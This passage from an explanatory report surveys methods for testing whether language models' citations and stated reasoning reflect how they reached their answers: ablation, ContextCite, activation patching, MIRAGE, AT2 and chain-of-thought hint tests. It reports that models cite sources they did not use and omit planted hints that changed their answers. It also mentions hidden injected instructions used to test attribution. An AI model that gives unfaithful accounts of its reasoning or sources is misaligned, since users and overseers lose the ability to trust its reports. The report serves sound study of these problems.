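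The researchers planted a four-word phrase in a retrieved but uncited passage. The attributable rate was 14.0% on NaturalQuestions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a set of web documents. The control rate was zero because removing the phrase restored the original context, in which the model had not cited that passage for the claim.

The control changed the result for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If citations anywhere in the answer count, the model cited the planted passage in 79% to 90% of trials with the phrase and in 100% of trials without it. The rate without the phrase was 100% because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited. Wallat and colleagues avoided mistaking such citations for an effect of the phrase by counting only those attached to it.

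The one-citation rule probably helps explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Qwen had to drop a supporting passage to cite the planted one, whereas Command-R+ could cite both. The tests also used different models and handled changed answers differently. The study's abstract describes roughly one citation in seven as unfaithful on Wikipedia questions, but this figure has the same problem as the 57%. It measures how often a planted phrase could move a citation, and the original citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful.

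The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Their rates were close to Qwen's, with one agent slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a small improvement. The results suggest that training a model for accuracy won't make its citations much more faithful.

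### Measuring the effect of removing a source

An *ablation* removes an input to see whether the output changes. For a cited document, the tester can compare the probability that the model gives to its original answer with the document, p, and without it, q. The *ablation effect* is the resulting fall in the log-odds of the answer:

ablation effect = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose a model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.92 with a document and 0.88 without it. The effect is

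ln(0.92 / 0.08) − ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.44 − 1.99 = 0.45

If the probability falls to 0.10 instead, the effect is

ln(0.92 / 0.08) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = 2.44 + 2.20 = 4.64

In the first case, the document multiplies the odds of "Kampala" by about 1.6, and the model would usually give the same answer without it. In the second, it multiplies them by about 100, so the answer depends heavily on the document.

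*The Deterministic Horizon* uses the plain difference in probability, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. This is easier to read, but it can hide large changes in the odds when the probability is near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.959 is also a difference of 0.04, but it makes a different answer 41 times as likely and lowers the log-odds by 3.75.

A large ablation effect doesn't mean the document supports the answer, since the model may have misread it. The effect is also measured by the probability of the original answer's exact wording, so if removing a document makes the model write "It's Kampala" instead of "Kampala", the effect may look large even though the claim is the same.

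### ContextCite

Removing one source at a time takes a run for each source and can miss sources that matter only in combination. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes many at once. It usually treats each sentence in the documents as a source and works as follows:

1. The program deletes a random subset of the sentences. Every subset is equally likely, so about half the sentences disappear each time.
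2. It gives the model the remaining text and calculates the probability of the original answer, without asking for a new one.
3. It converts this probability to log-odds and repeats the process with other subsets.
4. It fits a linear model to the results:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence remained and 0 if the program deleted it. The weight w is the sentence's estimated contribution, in the same units as the ablation effect. A weight of 4.64 predicts that deleting the sentence will lower the log-odds by 4.64, whatever else is in the context.

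In one example about Antarctic weather, the context had 98 sentences and the program made only 32 runs. Many different sets of weights could fit so few results. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. This works when an answer depends on only a few sentences, as the researchers found answers often do. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

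Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news-summarisation dataset, using the small open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five sentences with the highest weights and measured how much less likely the original statement became. They also tested how well the weights predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, which scored sentences by deleting them one at a time, by similarity to the answer, or by two kinds of internal signal. One of these signals, attention weights, worked nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi.

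These tests show that the weights predict what happens when someone deletes text, but they can't independently confirm that the model used a sentence when it had the whole context. Another experiment comes closer to confirming this because the researchers knew the cause. They hid instructions in the context that made the model give an undesirable response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Such instructions have a strong effect, so ordinary facts may be harder to trace.

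ContextCite can also find errors that a check of citation support would miss. If a model misreads a sentence, a support checker may find no source for the resulting claim, while ContextCite can identify the misread sentence.

### ProvenAI's three scores

*ProvenAI*, which scores answers, citations and influence separately, tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,405 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.53% correctly and averaged 71.55% for citation fidelity. It evidently often cited the right documents without giving an accepted answer. The 18-point difference doesn't show how often this happened, because accuracy is a share of questions and fidelity is an average F1 score.

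There is much less evidence on influence. Removing each of ten documents in turn takes 11 runs per question, including the original, so the researchers switched off the influence test for the full evaluation. Their results show an influence score of zero because they did not measure it. They report influence for only one worked example, in which the model correctly said that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited both expected documents.

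Their software couldn't read the model's probabilities, so they compared the outputs before and after each removal:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Each change is scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). ProvenAI classed only one of the two cited documents as influential, along with seven uncited documents. It calls this mismatch the "citation-influence gap".

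The example is weak evidence for such a gap. The average influence score was 0.97, so removing almost any document produced an answer that shared very few words with the original. Since no score can exceed 1, the lowest of the ten was at least 0.65. The cited document counted as uninfluential only because the cut-off depends on the median score for that question. Perhaps the model reworded its answer whenever the prompt changed. The researchers could test this by shuffling the documents and calculating the same score.

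The formula can also miss real influence. If removing a document lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may still give the same answer in the same words. The influence score would then be zero, even though the log-odds fell by 1.79.

### Two sources for the same fact

If two documents both name Kampala as the capital, removing either may change nothing, because the model can use the other. This would happen even if the model had relied on the document that the tester removed. The opposite problem arises when an answer needs both documents, as when one names a film's director and the other gives the director's birthplace. These are the probabilities of the correct answer in two imaginary cases:

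| | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents present | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Only A present | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Only B present | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Neither present | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect of removing only A | 0 | 4.64 |
| Effect of removing both | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Weight for each document in a linear fit | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Removing one document at a time suggests that neither mattered in the first case, and counts the same effect twice in the second. A plain linear fit to all four combinations gives the same weights in both cases, though LASSO would shrink them somewhat. A tester can tell the cases apart by looking at the individual runs, where the linear model's errors would be in opposite directions.

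Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often a fact needed to answer a question appears in more than one place in long documents such as financial reports, which may give a figure in a chart and repeat it in the text. Of 154 questions, 19.5% needed a fact that also appeared outside the location marked in the benchmark. The AI model Claude annotated these copies, but two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some, so the true rate may be closer to a third.

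The researchers then covered the marked passage, or every known copy, with grey boxes or a placeholder. They tested questions that had copies and that each model had answered correctly with nothing covered:

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked passage covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
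| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the marked passage, but not when they covered every copy of the fact in the document. A tester who covered only the marked passage would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples are small, and the researchers chose questions whose answers appeared more than once, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general. Some answers stayed correct even when the researchers tried to cover every copy, because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

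Any rule that rejects a citation when removing the source leaves the answer unchanged can fail when another source contains the same information. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes such a rule for an AI system that checks regulatory compliance. A citation to paragraph 7 of a document would be valid only if removing that paragraph changed the system's decision. If another document repeated the requirement, the rule would reject a citation that was both supported and faithful.

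ContextCite has a milder version of the problem. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on the text-only model, a marked passage with copies scored about a third as high as one without. The combined score of all the copies was roughly the same as that of a single passage without copies. So the method still detected the fact's influence, but a reader looking for one high-scoring source might have missed it.

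Another way to share credit is the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every possible order of adding the sources. It also splits credit between two identical documents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes this as an advantage, since it would reward publishers for original material. *MaxShapley* (2025) instead gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. But it relies on a language model's rating of how well each source supports the answer, so it is closer to measuring support than use.

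An audit works better if it removes all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in a passage, look for other passages that established it and cover them all. This closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked passage and covering every annotated copy, although the search found only about half of the pages with copies. This method can establish that an answer depends on a fact in the documents, but it can't identify which copy the model read.

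### Answers the model already knew

A model's parameters can hold another copy of the fact. A model that learned in training that Kampala is the capital may give the same answer without the document, as in the fall from 0.92 to 0.88. That small effect is consistent with the model ignoring the document, but also with it using the document when present and answering from memory without it.

A tester can first ask the questions without any documents and set aside those the model answers correctly. This makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but it leaves out common facts, where post-rationalisation from memory is most likely. The tester can also change the document to name Entebbe as Uganda's capital. If the model switches to "Entebbe" and cites the document, it must have used the document. If it still answers "Kampala", the conflict may have led it to answer from memory, even though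 it would have used a document that agreed. Invented facts avoid this conflict because the model can't have learned them in training, but it may process them differently from familiar ones.

### Unusual prompts and the number of runs

Editing the documents can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the fact under test. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, the model repeated the original phrase in only 63% to 70% of trials, even though they had added just a few words or one passage. ContextCite makes much larger changes, deleting half the sentences. This can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to or an argument without its conclusion, and the model may respond in ways it never would in normal use. Yuan and colleagues controlled for this by covering an equal area of random text, which changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of correct answers.

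The number of runs is another limit. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten documents requires testing 1,024 subsets, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact method is practical only for small numbers of documents. ContextCite needs far fewer runs, but its rankings can vary between samples. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs.

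A tester who can't read the model's probabilities has to estimate them by collecting many answers. They would need about 880 answers with the document and 880 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.92 and 0.88 at the usual 5% significance level. A fall to 0.10 would be obvious after a few answers with and without it. The tester also has to control the documents, which outsiders can't do for products such as Google's AI Overviews.

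## What happens inside a model when it cites

Changing the documents can show that an answer depends on them, but it can't always show whether the model got "Kampala" from a document or from its training. A researcher who has the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while answering, change some of them, and see whether the citation changes. Other methods use these internal numbers to generate citations instead of asking the model to write them.

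### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector of several thousand numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update comes from a set of *attention heads*. Each head gives a weight to every token so far and brings in information mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. For example, when the model processes "Uganda" in a question, a head can bring in information from the word "Uganda" in a document. No other part of the model moves information between tokens. The *feed-forward block* then works on each token separately. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful simplification, in which attention is how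 the model reads its documents and feed-forward blocks are how it recalls what it learned in training.

After the last layer, the model gives a score, called a *logit*, to every token it could write next. The difference between two scores determines how much more likely one token is than the other. If "[" scores 2 points higher than ".", the model is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to write "[".

### Activation patching

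*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which of them cause a behaviour. Van Dort and Heuss used it to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, cites. They took short factual questions from a collection called PopQA and wrote two prompts for each, one with a document that contained the answer and one with an irrelevant document. For the Uganda question, the irrelevant document might be "Lima is the capital of Peru." The two documents had the same structure and number of tokens, so each value in one run had a counterpart in the other.

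The prompt told the model to cite the document as [1] if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model could therefore start a citation with "[" or end the sentence with ".". The experiment then went as follows:

1. Run the model with the relevant document, save its internal values and record the score for "[" minus the score for ".".
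2. Do the same with the irrelevant document.
3. Repeat the run with the irrelevant document, but replace one internal value, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the relevant run.
4. Let the model finish its computation and record the score difference again.

The result is the share of the original gap that the replacement recovers:

recovery = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

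If the score difference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so this one value restores half of the preference for citing. Van Dort and Heuss also copied values from the irrelevant run into the relevant one, which shows which components are necessary for the citation.

### How the model decides to cite

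In the mechanism that van Dort and Heuss propose, the model first matches names. In the first layer, a feed-forward block adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but replacing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the country in the question as one that the document also mentions.

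Many heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, whereas restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing depends on several checks that must all succeed. If a citation requires five conditions, breaking any one prevents it, but repairing one does little while the other four still fail.

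The signals combine at the last token of the answer. There, a few later components, including the feed-forward block in layer 16 and an attention head in layer 24, raise the score of "[" relative to ".". The measure can't show whether a component promotes the citation or just makes the model less likely to end the sentence.

The choice of irrelevant documents may explain part of the result. They were randomly chosen facts about other subjects, so they lacked both the name in the question and the answer. Comparing them with relevant documents will therefore find components that respond to a matching name. A document such as "Uganda lies in East Africa", which has the name without the answer, would be more informative. If the model cited it, that would be good evidence that a matching name is enough to prompt a citation.

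### Citing alongside answering

If a model cites a document because it took the answer "Kampala" from there, its internal values at that word should strongly influence the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that those values were not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing and answering may be parallel processes. The model could decide to cite because "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question, while getting "Kampala" from memory.

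The answer's role may also have been weak because the model already knew these facts well. With the irrelevant document, it could only give the right answer from memory. If it used memory in both runs, its internal values for "Kampala" would be much the same in each, and swapping them would have little effect. Facts that appear only in the document might give a different result. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far answering and citing share the same components.

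An experiment on the same model offers some independent support. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one wherever it occurred in the retrieved passages, then asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 70 of 446 cases (15.7%), and 66 of those 70 answers carried a citation, even though no passage still contained the number. Answers that used the false number carried citations about as often (98%). Whether the model cited a passage therefore had little to do with where the number came from. However, the prompt included two worked examples with citations, which may have led the model to cite almost everything.

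The 15.7% also depends on how far the new number is from the true one. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. The model probably falls back on its memory more often when the dates are absurd.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies what happens when someone asks a model directly whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge. One hypothesis is that the model uses a trace it left in its stored internal values while answering. To test such explanations, the researchers changed or removed the values stored for the document after the model had answered, but kept those for the question and answer. If models keep such a trace, training them to use it when they cite might make their citations more faithful.

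### Turning the components up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether the components they had found could correct citation errors. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, they multiplied the outputs of the components that favoured citing by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. When the model had cited an irrelevant document, they multiplied the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6. This removed 9 of 13 spurious citations (69%), with a small loss of accuracy. With so few cases, the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

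Across all the PopQA questions, amplifying the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. A multiplier of only 1.1 gave the best balance. The intervention seems to make the model more likely to cite in general, rather than better at identifying which sources it used.

The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents. Van Dort and Heuss counted a response as correctly cited only if it cited every required document and no others. The intervention raised the number of questions that the model both answered and cited correctly from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, or 1.8%. Some responses used "from Document 1" instead of brackets, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

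The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%. This does not fit well with the idea that citing is separate from answering, because components used only for citing should not improve the answers. The components may also help the model read its documents, or the intervention may have made the responses more likely to contain the expected words in some other way.

These results come from one fairly small model answering questions about short facts. The patching experiments used a single sentence template and only examples in which the model clearly preferred "[" with one document and "." with the other. They located components that affect the citation but did not show which ones pass information to which. That would require *path patching*, which changes the signal between two components while leaving their other connections alone.

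### Citations from gradients

A system can also derive citations from the model's internal values, regardless of what the model itself cites. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MIRAGE, which first finds the tokens in an answer that depend on the documents. It compares the model's probabilities for each token with and without the documents, and selects the tokens whose probabilities change most.

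For each selected token, MIRAGE finds the one the model would have written without the documents. It then calculates how much each document token c contributed to the model's preference for the actual token:

influence of c = ‖ ∇_c [ p(actual token) − p(alternative token) ] ‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the difference in brackets changes when the numbers representing c change slightly. The vertical bars show the gradient's overall size. In one example, the word "few" in a document helps explain why the model wrote "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC". MIRAGE keeps the most influential document tokens, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

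If a document barely changes the probability of "Kampala", MIRAGE would probably not attach a citation to that word. This avoids crediting the document for an answer the model would likely have produced without it, but it also leaves the reader without a source that supports the answer.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements on 1,144 test examples in five languages. The two agreed 86.7% of the time when the researchers tuned a threshold on other labelled examples, and 83.4% without tuning. An entailment model reached 84.2% when the researchers first translated everything into English. They also tested MIRAGE on long answers from two models with seven billion weights each, using an entailment model to judge the citations. For Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the citations Zephyr wrote itself. For Llama 2, F1 rose only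 from 26.0 to 27.6, and precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2.

The human labels and the entailment model used in the two tests both measured whether a document supported the answer. Qi and colleagues argue that a method based on a model's internals is inherently closer to how the model uses its sources. This is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it because they didn't measure whether the model used the document.

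In one of their examples, an answer about library alarms said that entering a code on a keypad can *prevent* false alarms, while a document said that a code can *stop* the siren once it has started. The model and the entailment judge both cited this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as correct, and the document doesn't support the claim. But if the model had misread the document, a method meant to find the document's influence should have cited it.

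### Citations from attention

Attention weights require less extra computation because the model already calculates them while writing. Averaging the weights of all the heads is unreliable, as the ContextCite tests on Phi showed, because heads have different functions. In one example about an American football game, a head in layer 19 attended to the lengths of the field goals mentioned in the answer, while two other heads attended to unrelated words.

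AT2, described by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of a source = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θ_H A_H

Here A is a head's attention to the source while the model writes the statement, θ is the learned weight for that head, and H is the number of heads. The researchers made random deletions like ContextCite's, 32 for each of 2,000 examples, and trained the weights so that the scores predict the effects of the deletions. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one run, whereas ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer.

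The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with the same deletion tests as ContextCite. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat many deletions for each answer, even on Phi. It worked nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the type of question under test. They also applied it to a reasoning model with seven billion weights, to find which parts of its written reasoning influenced its final response.

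This is better evidence of influence than agreement with human labels is, because the test changes the model's input. But AT2 learns from deletions, so it has the same trouble as deletion tests with facts that appear in several documents or that the model already knows.

Attention weights can also miss information that a model rewords. A weight shows which text a head draws on, but not how the head transforms that text before passing it on. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that attention weights are good enough for finding heads that copy text literally, but overlook heads that retrieve it in another form. The paper instead scores each head by its contribution to the output.

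### Newer methods and larger models

Most tests have used models with fewer than ten billion weights. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. Its method removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the model's probabilities shift across the whole response. On questions that need several facts, it picked the sentence marked in the dataset about 10.7 points more often than other methods, including MIRAGE and ContextCite. It also balanced accuracy and computation better on Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion weights. However, the dataset marks the sentence that contains the answer, which isn't necessarily the one the model used.

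Li and colleagues looked for the responsible heads and feed-forward blocks only in models with up to nine billion weights. Masking the ten heads they identified changed the output more than masking ten random heads (average scores of 2.23 and 1.53), but the results for random heads varied widely. They also report that two ways of ranking the components agree, but their table gives correlations such as 6.83. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.

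*OmniTrace* (2026) extends attribution to audio, images and video, using models that include one with 30 billion weights. For audio and for images with text, the total attention from a sentence to its sources in the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni had a rank correlation of 0.60 with how much the sentence depended on them. For video, the correlation was only 0.26. An auditor would therefore have to test an attention score separately on each kind of material.

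### What the signals measure

Abbas and colleagues used their altered passages to test whether ten methods could tell answers from memory apart from answers taken from the documents. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer from memory than to one from the documents. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over six models:

| What the method measures | AUROC |
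|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed number when the documents are removed | 0.79 |
| A similar comparison over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Largest effect of removing a single passage | 0.61 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

The entailment model's failure is surprising because no passage in this experiment contained the remembered number, so a good support checker should have detected the conflict. Abbas and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That may happen in ordinary use, but this result is better evidence of how entailment models handle numbers.

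Even the best signal mostly detects whether the model could give the answer without any documents. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the answers, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at answers the model could give without documents, the AUROC of their own signal fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Signals measured with the documents present were no better than chance on five of the six models. The study compared the models' output probabilities and did not test methods that read attention or other internal values, which might do better.

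Dassen and colleagues did use such values to detect citations that don't support their statements. For each citation, they measured how closely its vector matched the text the model attended to, how much attention went to the first token of the prompt, how large the feed-forward updates were, and how closely those updates aligned with the attention updates. On long reports from Llama-3.1-8B, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.737. It found 69% of the unsupported citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were unsupported. In a report with 100 citations, about 19 would be unsupported, and the detector would flag roughly 13 of those along with 26 sound ones.

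Supported citations tended to come with larger feed-forward updates, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as the model's stored knowledge matching the source text. Post-rationalisation could produce the same pattern, and they can't distinguish the two explanations because they labelled only whether each citation was supported. In a smaller Llama model, the attention and feed-forward updates were more closely aligned for supported citations, but in the best detector for the larger model they were less aligned.

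### Using internal evidence in an audit

Reading the source checks support more reliably than any of these detectors, so internal evidence is mainly useful for testing faithfulness. Activation patching, MIRAGE and AT2 all need the model's weights, or at least access to its internal values, so outsiders can't apply them to a closed commercial product. The provider could apply them itself or give an auditor access. Testing an open model instead would reveal little about the product, because the signals differ so much even between two Llama models.

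The auditor would also need to know how often the signal is wrong for that particular model. One way to find out is to prepare questions for which the source of the answer is known. Some could come with documents containing invented facts, so that a correct answer must come from the document. Others could be questions the model answers reliably, paired with documents that don't contain the answer. The auditor could then measure how often the signal identifies the right source on questions that weren't used to develop it.

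Neither kind of test question covers the case in which the model has memorized that Kampala is the capital and the fact also appears in the document. A signal that works on those questions may fail here. To find out where the answer came from, researchers would have to trace it through the model, from the word "Kampala" in the document or from the feed-forward blocks that recall it. They would also have to show that blocking one route changes how the model arrives at the answer, even when the answer stays the same.

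## Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation

Tracing an answer through a model's layers requires the model's weights and a lot of work. Many models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and if that text recorded how they reached the answer, tracing would be much less necessary. Researchers often treat it as such a record. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning, using excerpts from each. About 22% of the papers relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, for their method or for a safety argument. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

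### Reasoning, explanations and summaries

Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Before answering, the model may write that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the three sides add up to 30 cm. This reasoning text is called a *chain of thought*. A model predicts each token from all the text so far, so the 13 can influence the 30. But the model might have produced the 30 even without writing the 13.

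If the person then asks how the model got 30, the model writes its explanation after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. The model might draw on some trace of its earlier computation, or it might just describe the textbook method.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought, can produce thousands of tokens before they answer, but many commercial products show users only a summary. The summary may leave out something that the chain of thought mentioned, so testing the chain of thought doesn't establish that the summary is faithful. The original reasoning may also have been good even if an explanation written afterwards is bad.

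### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong. In their chains of thought, the models never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for their choice. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

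In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each model and question, the test went as follows:

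1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Choose one of the three wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last step. Young measured it in two ways. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any text that matched a phrase such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged the rest. The two methods gave these results for the five hints that added text to the prompt:

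| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the program and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
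| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two measures differ most for the professor hint. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude found that their reasoning depended on the professor's opinion in only about half of the cases. The higher figure is more useful to a reader who wants to be warned that the hint was present, and the lower one to a reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer.

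Across all five hints, the rate was 69.7% according to Claude, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate. The ranking also depends on the method, since Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models according to Claude and first according to the program and panel.

Reported rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary so much that a single figure means little. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported 39%, while Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, reported 59%. Young's two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and different standards for acknowledgement explain the gap from the Anthropic result. The studies' materials overlap too little to show which explanation matters most.

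Some answers may also have changed by chance. In a sixth version of the test, Young moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and the models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs. If the position caused none of those switches, a similar number of chance switches could be among the 650 cases for the hint about an earlier conversation. Removing them would raise that hint's acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The correction would be much smaller for the other hints, which changed far more answers.

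### What a missing acknowledgement proves

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor. By that definition, reasoning is unfaithful if it never mentions a hint that changed the answer.

Others think this proves less than it seems to. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the 2023 test rules out the simple picture that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Something else evidently affected the answer too, but the written steps may still have contributed. For example, a professor's opinion could lead a model to consider option C first, and the model could then find an argument for C that settled its answer.

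This is a fair objection to calling the whole text a fabrication. But the hint still changed the answer, and a reader would want to know that. A doctor who reads three medical reasons for a diagnosis would judge them differently after learning that the model had proposed another diagnosis until the prompt named this one.

Even a high acknowledgement rate covers only the hints that the tester planted, and the model may mention those while omitting other influences. The rate can also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint points to an answer that the model could also justify by solving the puzzle, so its stated reasoning can look complete without mentioning the hint.

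Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the chains of thought and in the final responses. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the response. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one option, and a response of little more than a letter has no room to mention the hint. Either way, someone who saw only the response would usually not learn about the hint.

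### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A hint test checks what the stated reasoning leaves out. To check whether the model uses the reasoning it does state, a tester can edit that reasoning and see whether the answer changes, much as an ablation does with documents.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters relied on its stated reasoning to reach its answers. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

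One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, but it chose 4.67%. The written numbers clearly affected its answer.

The results varied a great deal between datasets. The scores in the last two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake:

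| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Change score, cut reasoning | Change score, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

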